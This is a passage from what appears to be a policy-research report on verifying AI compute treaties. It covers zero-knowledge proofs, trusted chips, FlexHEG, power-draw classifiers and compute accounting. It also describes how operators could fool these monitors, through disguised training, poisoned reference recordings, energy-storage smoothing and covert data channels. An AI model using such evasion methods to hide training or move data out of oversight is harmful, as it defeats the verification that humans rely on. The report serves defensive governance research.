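and an operator that exceeded its declared limit could no longer produce a valid proof. Checking only the amount of computing would cost about $15,000 to $25,000, because an oversized model, extra data or extra steps each conflict with the committed records in an obvious way. If the operator had trained on twice the declared data, for instance, seven random checks of the inputs would reveal it 99% of the time.

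A limit can also apply to the content of the data. The medical company could commit in advance to a dataset in which a public classifier, a program that sorts texts by topic, labels at least 90% of the texts as medical. The company would then prove how the classifier labeled a sample, without anyone outside needing to read the data. If the classifier mislabeled texts, a valid proof could still give a wrong picture of the data's content.

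Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working version in about 36 months (mid-2029) and list 13 problems to solve first. The most serious is that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a full language model, even one with a million weights, in a chip's native arithmetic. They concede that a fundamental obstacle to such a proof would force a redesign. Another of the 13 is that chips occasionally make undetected errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run of this size, and a dishonest operator could blame its own changes on them. The first version would exclude reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and models that send each token through only some of their parts, all of which frontier developers use.

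Three years looks optimistic, because the system's central step has not worked even at 1/400,000 of the intended scale. The design is still valuable because it shows that the prohibitive overhead comes from proving everything, which no verifier needs.

| Proof | What the operator commits to | What the proof establishes | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of an answer (zkLLM) | Weights | These weights gave this answer to this prompt | Weights and intermediate values |
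| Of a score (Liang and colleagues) | Weights, before seeing the test | These weights earn this score | Weights and training data |
| Of training (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Procedure, data, starting weights and intermediate values | The sampled steps followed the declared procedure | Procedure, data and weights |

### The dispute over sampled proofs

A similar argument about inference took place in mid-2026 over Plan A, a proposal to monitor most of the world's AI chips and ensure they run models but do not train them. The plan treated zero-knowledge proofs as too computationally demanding. A reviewer of the plan produced some and found the overhead even higher than zkLLM's. Proving one token took over a million times as long as generating it, partly because these proofs reproduced the chip's exact rounding and the test models were tiny.

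The reviewer nevertheless concluded that the cost was acceptable. If a data centre sets aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs, and each proof costs a million times the original work, it can prove one token in 10⁹:

0.001 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10⁻⁹

The operator first commits to all the tokens, and the verifier then picks at random which ones the operator must prove. Cankaya's fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day. At 600 tokens per answer, it would produce about 10¹³ tokens a day, so the operator would have to prove about 10,000 of them.

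An operator could expect to output about a billion false tokens before a check caught one. Each token is one of roughly 200,000 possibilities and carries about two bytes, so the operator could pass about two gigabytes of hidden data out of the monitored machines. The reviewer did not find that alarming. A co-author of the plan, who had assumed that the operator would need to prove every token, agreed that the overhead might be tolerable.

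After consulting specialists, the author raised an objection. A token depends on everything before it in the conversation, so a proof has to cover the whole context. With an average context of 10,000 tokens, each proof would take 10,000 times more computation, and the data centre could prove only one token in 10¹³, which is one proof a day for Cankaya's fleet.

The reviewer replied that a proof could cover a single step instead of going back to the beginning. As a model reads each token, it stores two lists of numbers per layer, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. The operator could publish fingerprints of these lists as the model runs. A proof would then show only that the stored keys and values lead to the next token and the new entries for that step. If an earlier entry was false, sampling the step that produced it could expose the error.

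This reply is correct about the cost, but it changed the reviewer's estimate of how much data could go undetected. Each step now outputs a token and its new keys and values, which take up about 30 kilobytes in a large current model. A billion false steps could therefore carry about 30 terabytes. The reviewer accepted the correction but still thought the amount was tolerable.

On these figures, the shorter proofs hardly reduce the hidden capacity. If the operator proved the entire context each time, and each proof covered one token, it could expect to pass 10¹³ false tokens of two bytes each, or about 20 terabytes. The shorter proofs allow only 1/10,000 as many false steps, but each one can carry about 10,000 times as much data.

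Whether 30 terabytes is tolerable depends on what the verifier wants to prevent. One full update for a model with a trillion weights takes about a terabyte at one byte per weight, so 30 terabytes holds about thirty updates, or more with compression. A large training run needs thousands or millions. The limit would therefore seriously hinder a secret training run spread over many machines, but it would not prevent the theft of a model, which takes only one terabyte, unless something else kept the stored keys and values inside the building. The figures are also averages. An operator has a 37% chance of taking a billion false steps unnoticed, and the verifier reaches 95% detection only at about three billion, or 90 terabytes.

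Proving a whole-number version of the model was about ten times faster. But that version sometimes ranks a different token first than the real model does, which gives the operator about 0.3 bits of freedom in choosing each token.

Software errors are a less visible risk. A proof system translates a computation into a long list of equations, and if the programmer leaves one out, an operator may be able to prove a false claim without anyone noticing. Such omissions have been found in other zero-knowledge software. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, can guard against them, and Anthropic's FlashProve report devotes a chapter to it. A treaty should require formal verification because one such flaw would undermine every proof at once.

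### Certificates from protected chips

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that encrypts its memory and can certify which program it started. The chip holds the encryption key in hardware, where even the data centre's administrators cannot reach it. Companies developed these environments so that customers could use rented computers without exposing their data to the computers' owners.

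The certificate depends on a chain of trust. When the machine starts, a small program built permanently into the chip fingerprints the next piece of software before handing over control. That software fingerprints the one after it, and so on up through the operating system to the AI program. At each stage the chip updates a running record,

new record = hash(old record, fingerprint of the next stage)

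so a change anywhere in the chain alters the final value. The chip signs this value with a private key that it alone holds, along with a fresh random number from the verifier, which stops the operator from reusing an old certificate. The manufacturer vouches for the key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the record with the value that the approved software should produce.

Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, distinguishes a chip signing certificates from secure boot, in which a chip starts only software with an approved signature. Unlike secure boot, signing certificates requires a secret key on the chip, and anyone who extracts that key can forge them.

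A workload certificate extends the method to cover the job as well as the program. It could link the fingerprint of the medical company's training code and dataset to the fingerprint of the resulting checkpoint, or link an answer to a particular model and prompt. A protected environment could also run an AI auditor that reads secret records and releases only a verdict.

Trusted hardware adds far less overhead than a cryptographic proof. In Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), running a model of about 32 billion weights in an H100's protected mode added less than 1% to the response time for inputs of about 8,000 tokens. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use protected environments for private AI services. A verifier could build on that work, because a user's app checks a certificate much as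 an inspector would.

The certificate identifies a program by its fingerprint, but establishing what the program does still requires the source code and a way to confirm that the running program was built from it. Gloria Z warns that a setting or file outside the measured chain can change how the software behaves without changing the certificate. She considers this perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail.

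A larger gap is that a certificate covers only one protected environment, and the same machine can host another that runs something else. In Gloria Z's example, if 1% of the capacity of 10,000 chips were left out of every certificate, it could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100 days.

### Why rival states may reject them

Researchers have broken protected environments many times. Some attacks used physical access to interfere with the connection between a processor and its memory. In others, software on the same machine inferred secrets from side effects of the processor's work, such as its power use or the shortcuts it takes to run faster. Manufacturers can fix some of these weaknesses with updates, but others are part of the hardware.

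Cloud customers can accept this, since their main worry is a curious administrator, and locked cages and cameras help keep intruders away from the chips. Under a treaty, however, the government being inspected has physical control of the building and the chips, so physical attacks are the most important case for an inspector. According to noze, Nvidia's own documentation for the H100 says its protected mode is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

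The keys are a political problem as well as a technical one. Intel, AMD and Nvidia certify the keys in their own chips. Anyone who controls a manufacturer's certifying key could issue valid certificates for computations that never took place, without owning a chip. China would have to trust that no American agency had pressured an American manufacturer, and the United States would have the same concern about Chinese chips. Gloria Z thinks most of the known weaknesses can be fixed with enough work, but regards this dependence on the manufacturer as one of the hardest problems. That pessimism seems right, because a better chip would not help a government that distrusts the company that made it.

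### FlexHEG

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) are an attempt to design a chip that two rivals could both trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, much simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could inspect and encrypt the data and sign statements about it. If anyone tried to open the case, a separate circuit would erase the signing keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

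The guarantee processors in a data centre could combine their records into a general statement, such as that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. They could also enforce rules. For example, a developer could enforce the "recipients" line of the medical declaration by encrypting the model so that only named devices can run it. The 40 hospitals would have working copies, but a stolen copy would not run on other devices.

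To make the device acceptable to both sides, Petrie and colleagues want its design to be fully open and its supply chain monitored to everyone's satisfaction. Open designs for security chips already exist. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan and Caliptra, and notes that some open designs are already in commercial products. Manufacturing is harder to make transparent than a design, and publishing a design does not guarantee that a particular chip follows it.

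Someone also has to set the rules that the chips enforce. In the proposal, this could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states voting together, and the chips might stop working unless they received an update about every three months. A country that depended on such chips would be giving that group the power to shut down part of its economy. Verification does not require enforcement, and governments would more easily accept a version that only signs statements.

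Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who favour a rival approach, estimate that special verification chips would take six to ten years to develop and deploy.

### Choosing between the routes

| Route | Added cost | What the verifier sees | What both sides must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
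| Proofs of sampled inference | Over a thousand times the original work for each proved token, but few tokens need proof | The truth of the claim and usually the model's design | Mathematics and the proof software | Laboratory systems for models of 13 to 31 billion weights |
| Proofs of sampled training | 2–10% forecast | The truth of the claim | The same, plus the network taps | Forecast for 2029; central step not yet demonstrated |
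| Workload certificates | Under 1% in one inference test | A program's fingerprint, plus the code if someone must judge it | The chip's manufacturer and its keys | In commercial use for private inference |
| FlexHEG | A sealed case and extra processor for every chip | Whatever statement the parties agree on | An open design, monitored factories and the case | Design stage |

Certificates are the obvious choice for a cloud provider or a national regulator. Current chips support them, the overhead is negligible, and the parties already rely on the same manufacturers for everything else. A company that attacked its own hardware to fake a certificate would take a serious legal risk to hide something an employee could report.

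Sampled proofs are more promising than trusted hardware for verification between rival states, because neither side has to trust the other's chips or show its code. Inference should come first, since the proofs already work on real models and the remaining problems are mostly about speed. Until proofs of training exist, rivals would have to rely on replaying training runs in a jointly guarded cluster, with certificates only as supporting evidence.

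## Telling training from inference by power draw and telemetry

Replay, proofs and certificates all start from work the operator has declared. A chip's power draw reflects everything it does, declared or not, and an outsider can measure it without reading any code or data. From these measurements, the outsider can tell roughly what kind of work the chip is doing, mainly whether it is training a model or running one. Researchers call this workload classification. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses the separate problem of estimating how much computing took place.

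### What cloud providers can already infer

Besides holding billing records, cloud providers already monitor power use and the traffic between machines to keep their clusters running well, as Heim and colleagues found in *Governing Through the Cloud*. For the same purpose, some also record how busy each chip's cores and memory are.

Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to stand out in telemetry records. It would occupy tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, and the chips would exchange data with each other in regular patterns but send little to the internet. A provider could ask a customer what a large job was for, check the answer with an automatic classifier, and investigate if the result was inconclusive.

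In earlier research, classifiers were 95% accurate at telling apart AI jobs that used ten different model designs. Heim and colleagues doubted that classifiers would do as well in a commercial data centre, because the earlier researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with standard software on a few kinds of machine. Heim's team also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

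### Why training leaves a different trace

A training step runs data through the model (the forward pass), computes the gradient (the backward pass), and changes the weights (the optimizer update). Inference uses only the forward pass. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a piece of text therefore takes about three times as much computation as running only the forward pass on it. An operator can spread the extra energy use over time, but can't avoid it without training less.

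The optimizer update involves little arithmetic but a lot of reading from and writing to memory, so the chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle and its current drops briefly. According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), this dip is the most distinctive sign of training on a single chip. In a large training run, all the chips also have to exchange gradients at every step. Published measurements suggest that their power draw falls by about 30% during the exchange, roughly once a second.

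Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model reads the prompt, processing many tokens at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy and draws a lot of power. It then generates its answer one token at a time during decode, when the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. A busy server adds and removes requests at every step of decoding, so its power draw fluctuates irregularly.

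Prefill is the hardest kind of inference to tell from training, because it does the same arithmetic as training's forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, most of them prefill or image recognition. In 101 of the 286, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training. A classifier therefore needs to use how the measurements change over time, not just their averages.

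None of these differences depends on what the data is about. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) expect a model to look very similar whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. Suppose the medical company declares that some of its chips are answering hospitals' questions. Power measurements might reveal that the chips were training a new model instead, but not that they were answering a weapons laboratory's questions.

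### Classifiers that learn from examples

Nvidia chips have built-in counters for quantities such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Software can read them once a second without measurably slowing the job. Rahman and Tajdari collected readings from nine of these counters in 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, ranging from a laptop model to the B200, a data-centre chip. They trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. It correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second stretches as training or not, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. On undisguised work, a classifier trained on readings from eight of the chip types was more than 99% accurate on the ninth.

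An operator that controls the monitoring software could return false readings or replay old ones. Against such an operator, Rahman and Tajdari's method would need tamper-resistant counters, a signed connection to the verifier and protection for the monitoring program. A cloud provider checking a customer has an easier task, because the customer controls only the programs it runs.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200 instead of reading the counters. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 25 non-AI tasks and 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The sensor took about ten million readings a second, but accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one reading in 256, so a verifier could use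 a much slower instrument. A more serious limitation is that the inference traces contained only prefill-style work, so the 97% figure does not cover generating answers, which is a large part of what a commercial server does.

Measuring power outside the computer can also expose a disguise that the AI chip's own counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari also measured power at the wall with an ordinary smart plug for 49 runs on a desktop computer. In undisguised runs, everything apart from the AI chip drew about 70 to 80 watts. Some disguises made the computer's main processor work so hard that this figure rose to between 180 and 230 watts.

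### Detection under disguise

Both pairs of researchers also altered training to make it look like other work. A real operator might use a disguise that nobody has anticipated, so the researchers tested each class of disguise on a classifier trained on other classes but not that one.

| Class of disguise | Tested by | Training detected | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how heavily the chip works | Rahman and Tajdari | 59–100% | Not reported |
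| Using less memory or imitating other software | Rahman and Tajdari | 80–100% | Not reported |
| Mixing training with inference | Rahman and Tajdari | 87–100% | Not reported |
| Spreading disguised training over several chips | Rahman and Tajdari | 99.6–100% | Not reported |
| Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | Rahman and Tajdari | 43–87% | Not reported |
| Reshaping the update, slowing down, or mixing with inference | Gargiulo and Kulp | At least 99% | 28–56% |
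| Training a small part of the model, mixed with inference | Gargiulo and Kulp | 48–88% | 34–69% |

Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection in the last row to at least 98% by adding a rule that checks for the dip in current during the optimizer update. But they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the improvement doesn't show how well the rule would work against a new disguise.

For five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. In the last round, the evader could study the previous classifier's inner workings, and its best disguise escaped detection 94% of the time. After retraining on examples of these disguises, the classifier caught 100% of them. They conclude that the defender has the advantage, but this holds only if the defender can obtain examples, and an operator with a working disguise has every reason to keep it secret. For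 a treaty, the 43% is therefore a better guide than the 100%. The verifier should also keep its classifier secret.

### Templates instead of attributes

Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative in which the verifier records what each permitted job looks like, such as inference with a particular version of Llama on 128 H100s, and flags any chip activity that doesn't match. Inspectors could then review the code.

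Nuclear inspectors face a similar choice when they confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead without learning its design. The attribute method checks for a few agreed properties, such as more than two kilograms of plutonium with a suitable mix of isotopes. The template method compares the container's radiation with a recording from a warhead they believe to be real. Kane, Lemley and colleagues (2000) explain in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* that the agreed attribute ranges have to fit many designs, so they may be too wide to exclude a fake. A template covers only one type of warhead. The comparison can also be much stricter, because a trusted computer makes it without showing inspectors the secret measurements.

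A classifier trained on examples is similar to the attribute method, since it detects general features of training on any chip and with any model. Comparing a chip with recordings of its declared work is closer to the template method. This is harder to fool because hidden training has to resemble one specific job, rather than merely look unlike training. The analogy is loose because a warhead inspector confirms that a declared object is present, while this verifier is trying to confirm that nothing undeclared is running.

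A template is useful only if the reference item is real. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, call confirming this the method's most fundamental challenge, and suggest choosing the reference, or "golden warhead", at random from deployed weapons. A country that relies on its missiles has presumably put working warheads on at least some of them. A verifier has no such assurance in a data centre, because the operator controls what the chips are running during the recording.

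### A check that knows only the declared work

Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested this approach with measurements from outside the chip, so ran one on a single H200, using 23.4 hours of recordings of electrical current. The declared work consisted of prefill, decoding and idling, all with one small language model of 168 million weights. Kimpson fitted an isolation forest only to recordings of this work. This program repeatedly divides the data at random until each five-second window of current is separated from the rest. An unusual window takes fewer divisions to isolate and so gets a higher score.

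Kimpson set the alarm threshold using a second set of recordings of declared work, so that 5% of the windows in those recordings would exceed it. The monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows were above the threshold, so that a single odd window would not trigger one.

On the test day, Kimpson hid episodes of training lasting 5 to 240 seconds within declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 that Kimpson scored. An alarm was already active when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds. In separate recordings, the check flagged at least 99.9% of windows for each of five classes of disguise, although it was built without examples of any of them.

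The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was decoding for only 29 minutes of that time and idle for the rest. It never did any prefill. There were no false alarms during decoding, but the test was so short that the true rate could still be as high as six an hour on one chip, which would be unmanageable across a data centre.

The margin was also thin. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. A high score indicates only that the work was unlike what was declared. The monitor was in alarm almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work, and the check flagged every window of a run that computed updates and then discarded them. A verifier would have to investigate an alarm before accusing anyone of training.

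Kimpson compared the check with several classifiers. One built from examples of training on the same chip also detected all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms during the 29 minutes of decoding. Kimpson also rebuilt two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's traces. The one built with examples of disguised training caught all three runs in which training and inference shared the chip, but it flagged every window of declared prefill as training. The one built without those examples flagged only 2.4% of the prefill but missed one of the three runs completely. A verifier could not have predicted either result from the traces used to build the classifiers, which is a strong reason to record declared work on the chips that the verifier will monitor.

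### Loud and silent failures

Kimpson then repeated the test with faulty reference recordings. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms during declared work, so the verifier can see that something is wrong with the reference. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training but raises no alarms during declared work, so it appears to be working normally.

| Reference recordings | Alarms during declared work | Hidden training | Failure |
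|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | One in 8.8 hours | All 188 episodes detected | None |
| Only decoding recorded | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Alarm usually on before an episode began | Loud |
| Only decoding used to fit the program, but idling also used to set the threshold | None | All 188 episodes missed | Silent |
| Some training included when setting the threshold | Fewer than with a clean reference | The hardest case to detect missed completely | Silent |

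The first silent failure can happen without any cheating. The program gave idle chips high scores because its earlier data included none. The threshold would have been 0.569 if the second set of recordings had contained only decoding. Adding idling raised it to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training.

An operator could cause the second silent failure by training while the verifier was recording. Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to the 340 windows (about half an hour) used to set the threshold. The threshold is set so that 5% of windows score above it. The training windows made up just over 5% of the total, so the threshold rose to the level of their scores. Training can also contaminate the recordings used to fit the program. When training made up 7% of those recordings, the monitor no longer flagged any part of an ordinary run that trained all the model's weights.

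The verifier can test for silent failures by running known training and checking whether the monitor flags it. Ordinary training would be enough to expose the failure caused by the idle recordings, because that monitor flagged only 0.17% of it. It would not expose the failure caused by 90 seconds of training, because that monitor flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the hidden run that most resembled declared work. The known training therefore has to be as close to declared work as anything the operator might hide. Kimpson also recommends that verifiers watch the chips while making the recordings and spread the recordings over several days. In a rough test, a monitor using references from a few minutes of one session flagged 29% of honest decoding on other days.

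The experiment used one chip and one small model. The disguises did not adapt to the detector, nor did they include the class that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to catch. A commercial operator runs many models under changing loads and replaces them often. Kimpson didn't measure how much recording that would require, but Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to need access to the code whenever a new type of job appears. Until someone tests the method on a realistic mix of jobs, it suits machines with a short and stable list of permitted work, such as a cluster that serves only a few approved models.

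### One meter for a whole data centre

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, consider a single meter on the data centre's supply, which would be easier to install than a current sensor on each of 10,000 chips. The dip in one chip's current is too fast and too small to be useful at this level, but the gradient exchange makes the whole cluster's power rise and fall about once a second. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, reports that this kind of rhythm can also reveal training from measurements on the electricity grid.

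The rhythm is not perfectly regular, because each step has to wait for the slowest chip. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a method developed for tracking sounds in sonar. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency. It then looks for a steady or slowly drifting rhythm by finding the path through the frames with the highest score:

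*V* = (1/*N*) max [Σⱼ *L*ⱼ(*k*ⱼ) − Σⱼ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁|]

*N* is the number of frames, *k*ⱼ is the index of the path's frequency band in frame *j*, and *L*ⱼ is the logarithm of that band's strength relative to the median band. A path loses one point each time it moves to a neighbouring band. If *L* is 1 in all 36 frames and the path never moves, *V* is 1, which is above the alarm threshold of about 0.91. If the path moves one band between each frame and the next, *V* falls to about 0.03.

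In simulations, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Searching for a fixed frequency worked 98% of the time when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% of the time when it drifted substantially.

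Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight classes of disguise, most of which barely reduced detection. The strongest disguise they found hid 73% of five-minute windows, but by combining evidence from many windows, the verifier caught 87% of the runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day-long run. Watching for longer would not necessarily help, since nearly all the runs missed on the first day produced too little evidence for the test to ever flag them. The disguise also made learning less efficient, so a small test model needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. At that rate, the medical company's 29-day run would take 56 days on the same chips. It is unknown whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model, because the test model had only 30 million weights.

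These results come from simulated power readings. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measured traces to check the inference part against. Their method detects a rhythm in the power draw, and servers that only do prefill or computers processing a large batch of stored prompts can have a similar rhythm. An operator allowed to do some fine-tuning would also trigger alarms. The method doesn't cover training in which the chips do not work in step.

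Energy storage could make the meter useless by smoothing the data centre's power draw. Operators may install it legitimately, because large swings in demand cause problems for the grid. The verifier could instead place a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat the study with an external meter on a real multi-chip training run, but do not yet have the hardware.

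## Accounting for undeclared work and limiting what the machines can do

A power meter may show that someone is training a model, but the verifier also needs to know how much computing the declared jobs don't account for. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. The verifier estimates all the computing the known machines did and subtracts the part that verified declarations explain. If the remainder is too small for a large job, no large undeclared job can have run on those machines.

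### Three ways to balance the account

Chip-hours are the easiest quantity to count. Baker and colleagues suggest an electricity meter on the unit that powers each server, with seals and cameras to reveal tampering. Inspectors would also look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. The verifier would then compare the total chip-hours with the number the declared jobs would need if a competent operator ran them at achievable utilisation.

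In 30 days, the medical company's 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours. At the declared 40% utilisation, its run takes 6.9 million of them, so less than 4% remains for anything else. If utilisation is actually 50%, the run takes only 5.6 million, leaving 1.6 million, or 23% of the supply, unaccounted for. Those hours would be enough for about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or nine times the compute used to train GPT-3.

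The company may simply have badly tuned software. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend basing the assumed utilisation on what similar jobs have achieved, which for training is often around 50%. The verifier could also help an honest company reach that level, perhaps for a fee, since the company would save money by running more efficiently. Between rival states, such help would mean handing over technology, though the fee would partly compensate for that. A gap of 23% justifies more questions but not an accusation, because ordinary differences in engineering skill could easily account for 40% utilisation rather than 50%.

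The verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' energy use and compare it with the declared number. This is harder for training, where chips often repeat calculations because recomputing a result can be faster than storing and fetching it. The forward pass is about a third of a training step. A company that repeats all of it does four operations for every three that the training strictly requires, so a verifier who allowed for no repetition would find a quarter of the operations unexplained. If the verifier did allow for repetition, a company could claim to repeat calculations and use those operations for undeclared work. Inference normally involves no such repetition, so the energy method suits it better.

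Baker and colleagues' remaining method counts a chip-hour as explained only if the chip's power draw, or another physical signature, matches that of a verified job. It would fail if an operator could fit the declared job into fewer hours while preserving its signature, and nobody has established how feasible that is. The method works best alongside the chip-hour count, because an operator that exceeded the assumed utilisation would probably have changed its program, and the change might show up in the power draw.

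The LessWrong post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the share of computing that goes to training, reveal little about whether a company is obeying the rules. This is true of purpose, because the declared jobs can add up to the total even if every declared purpose is false. But a total does limit how large an undeclared job can be, which replaying declared jobs cannot do.

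### How much work a power meter can miss

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate how much hidden work could escape the energy method even with a perfect meter. They assume that the declared job really ran, and write a chip's power draw as

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy each operation takes, and *P*₀ is the power the chip draws for everything else. The meter measures only *P*. On an NVIDIA A100, *r* ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format and partly on the data. Even for 16-bit numbers alone, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19.

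A verifier who wants to avoid false accusations has to accept any total that honest work could have produced at the expensive end of the range. If the declared work was actually at the cheap end, the difference is available for hidden work. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so the bound is the smaller of an energy limit and a time limit:

*β* = min[ (*h*(*r*ₕᵢ − *r*ₗₒ) + *e*₀) ÷ *r*꜀ , *γ*(1 − *h*) ]

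Here *β* is the hidden work and *h* the declared work, both as fractions of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. *e*₀ is the uncertainty about background power, *r*꜀ is the least energy a hidden operation can use, and *γ* is how many times faster the chip runs in the hidden job's format. For declared 16-bit work and hidden 8-bit work on an A100, *e*₀ is about 0.13 picojoules, *r*꜀ is 0.51 and *γ* is 2. In the worst case, *h* = 0.42, the energy limit is (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) ÷ 0.51 and the time limit is 2 × (1 − 0.42), both about 1.16.

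The meter cannot rule out a hidden job larger than the most work the chip could have done in the declared format. If H100s behave like A100s, the medical company's 40% utilisation is almost exactly the worst case for the verifier. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, because a real chip may be unable to reach all the extremes that favour a cheater at once. Kimpson, Baker and Graham constructed pairs of honest and cheating runs that used the same energy, and the cheating runs hid work worth up to 41% of the chip's capacity.

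More information or stronger assumptions lower the bound. Each row of this table also includes the conditions above it:

| Condition | Largest hidden job, as a fraction of capacity |
|---|---|
| The verifier has checked the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier has re-run the declared work and measured its energy cost | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two tested language-model workloads | 0.071 |
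| Background power is that of a chip already loaded with work | 0.059 |

Re-running the work helps only if the verifier knows how fast the chip's clock was running, because clock speed and voltage also affect how much energy the work uses. No deployable method can establish the clock speed yet, and without it the bound stays near 1. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's hardware uses almost the same energy as the operator's. With chips from different vendors, it might be about 0.54.

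All the measurements come from the built-in energy counters of individual A100s, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham don't extend the bound to a whole data centre. Even the lowest value would be equivalent to 590 chips if it applied to the medical company's cluster. Energy is therefore a useful check on other evidence, but too imprecise to be the main way of accounting for undeclared work.

### Simulations and other non-AI work

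AI chips can also run weather models, physics simulations and other scientific programs. These are harder to account for because the verifier has less idea how efficiently a competent operator would run them. If a company declares a simulation of 10²⁴ operations at 5% utilisation, the job would take 5.6 million chip-hours. If the program could have run at 50%, it would have needed only 0.56 million, a tenth of what the company claimed.

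Baker and colleagues list several ways around this. The operator could move the simulation to ordinary processors, or do the task with a neural network so that the existing checks on AI workloads apply. Otherwise, the two sides could develop a replay method for that program, or the verifier could examine its code and data movements to confirm that it isn't AI. If the work isn't secret, the verifier can inspect it directly.

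Open inspection is the obvious choice for a weather service, which has little to hide. For secret simulations, the cleanest solution is to move them to processors other than AI chips, although this may be slower and more expensive. A treaty that allowed secret simulations to run on AI chips with only a label to identify them would create a very large exemption.

### Jobs split between providers

An account that covers one data centre can balance even if a customer has divided a large job among several. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to "structuring" in finance, where a criminal breaks up a large payment to stay below the reporting threshold. A customer might run the pieces one after another, each continuing from the previous one's weights, or run them at the same time and exchange updates.

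Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training, that these providers verify their customers' identities, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. The providers already collect most of the necessary technical data. Detection then works in two stages:

1. **Classify each job.** The provider compares the job's total operations, operations per second and traffic between machines with three thresholds. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds any of them counts as potential training.
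2. **Add up related jobs.** For each customer, the verifier combines potential training jobs that ran in sequence. It also combines simultaneous jobs that exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the combined operations or speed exceed a legal threshold, somebody inspects the jobs.

For a law that applies above 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging individual jobs at 10²⁴. They would also set a speed threshold so that a run below it takes at least three or four years, by which time its model would be out of date. Splitting the run into more than a hundred pieces would not help the customer much, because the speed threshold would still catch them. Disguising the job would not help either, because a disguise can add activity but cannot reduce the operations, speed or traffic that training requires.

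This caution causes many false alarms. Completing 10²⁶ operations in three years takes about 10¹⁸ a second, the peak speed of only a thousand H100s. Many honest customers rent more than that, and all of them would count as possibly training a model. Seferis and Fist think the extra inspections are manageable because few companies can pay for frontier training. That argument was stronger when frontier training required more chips than almost anyone else used.

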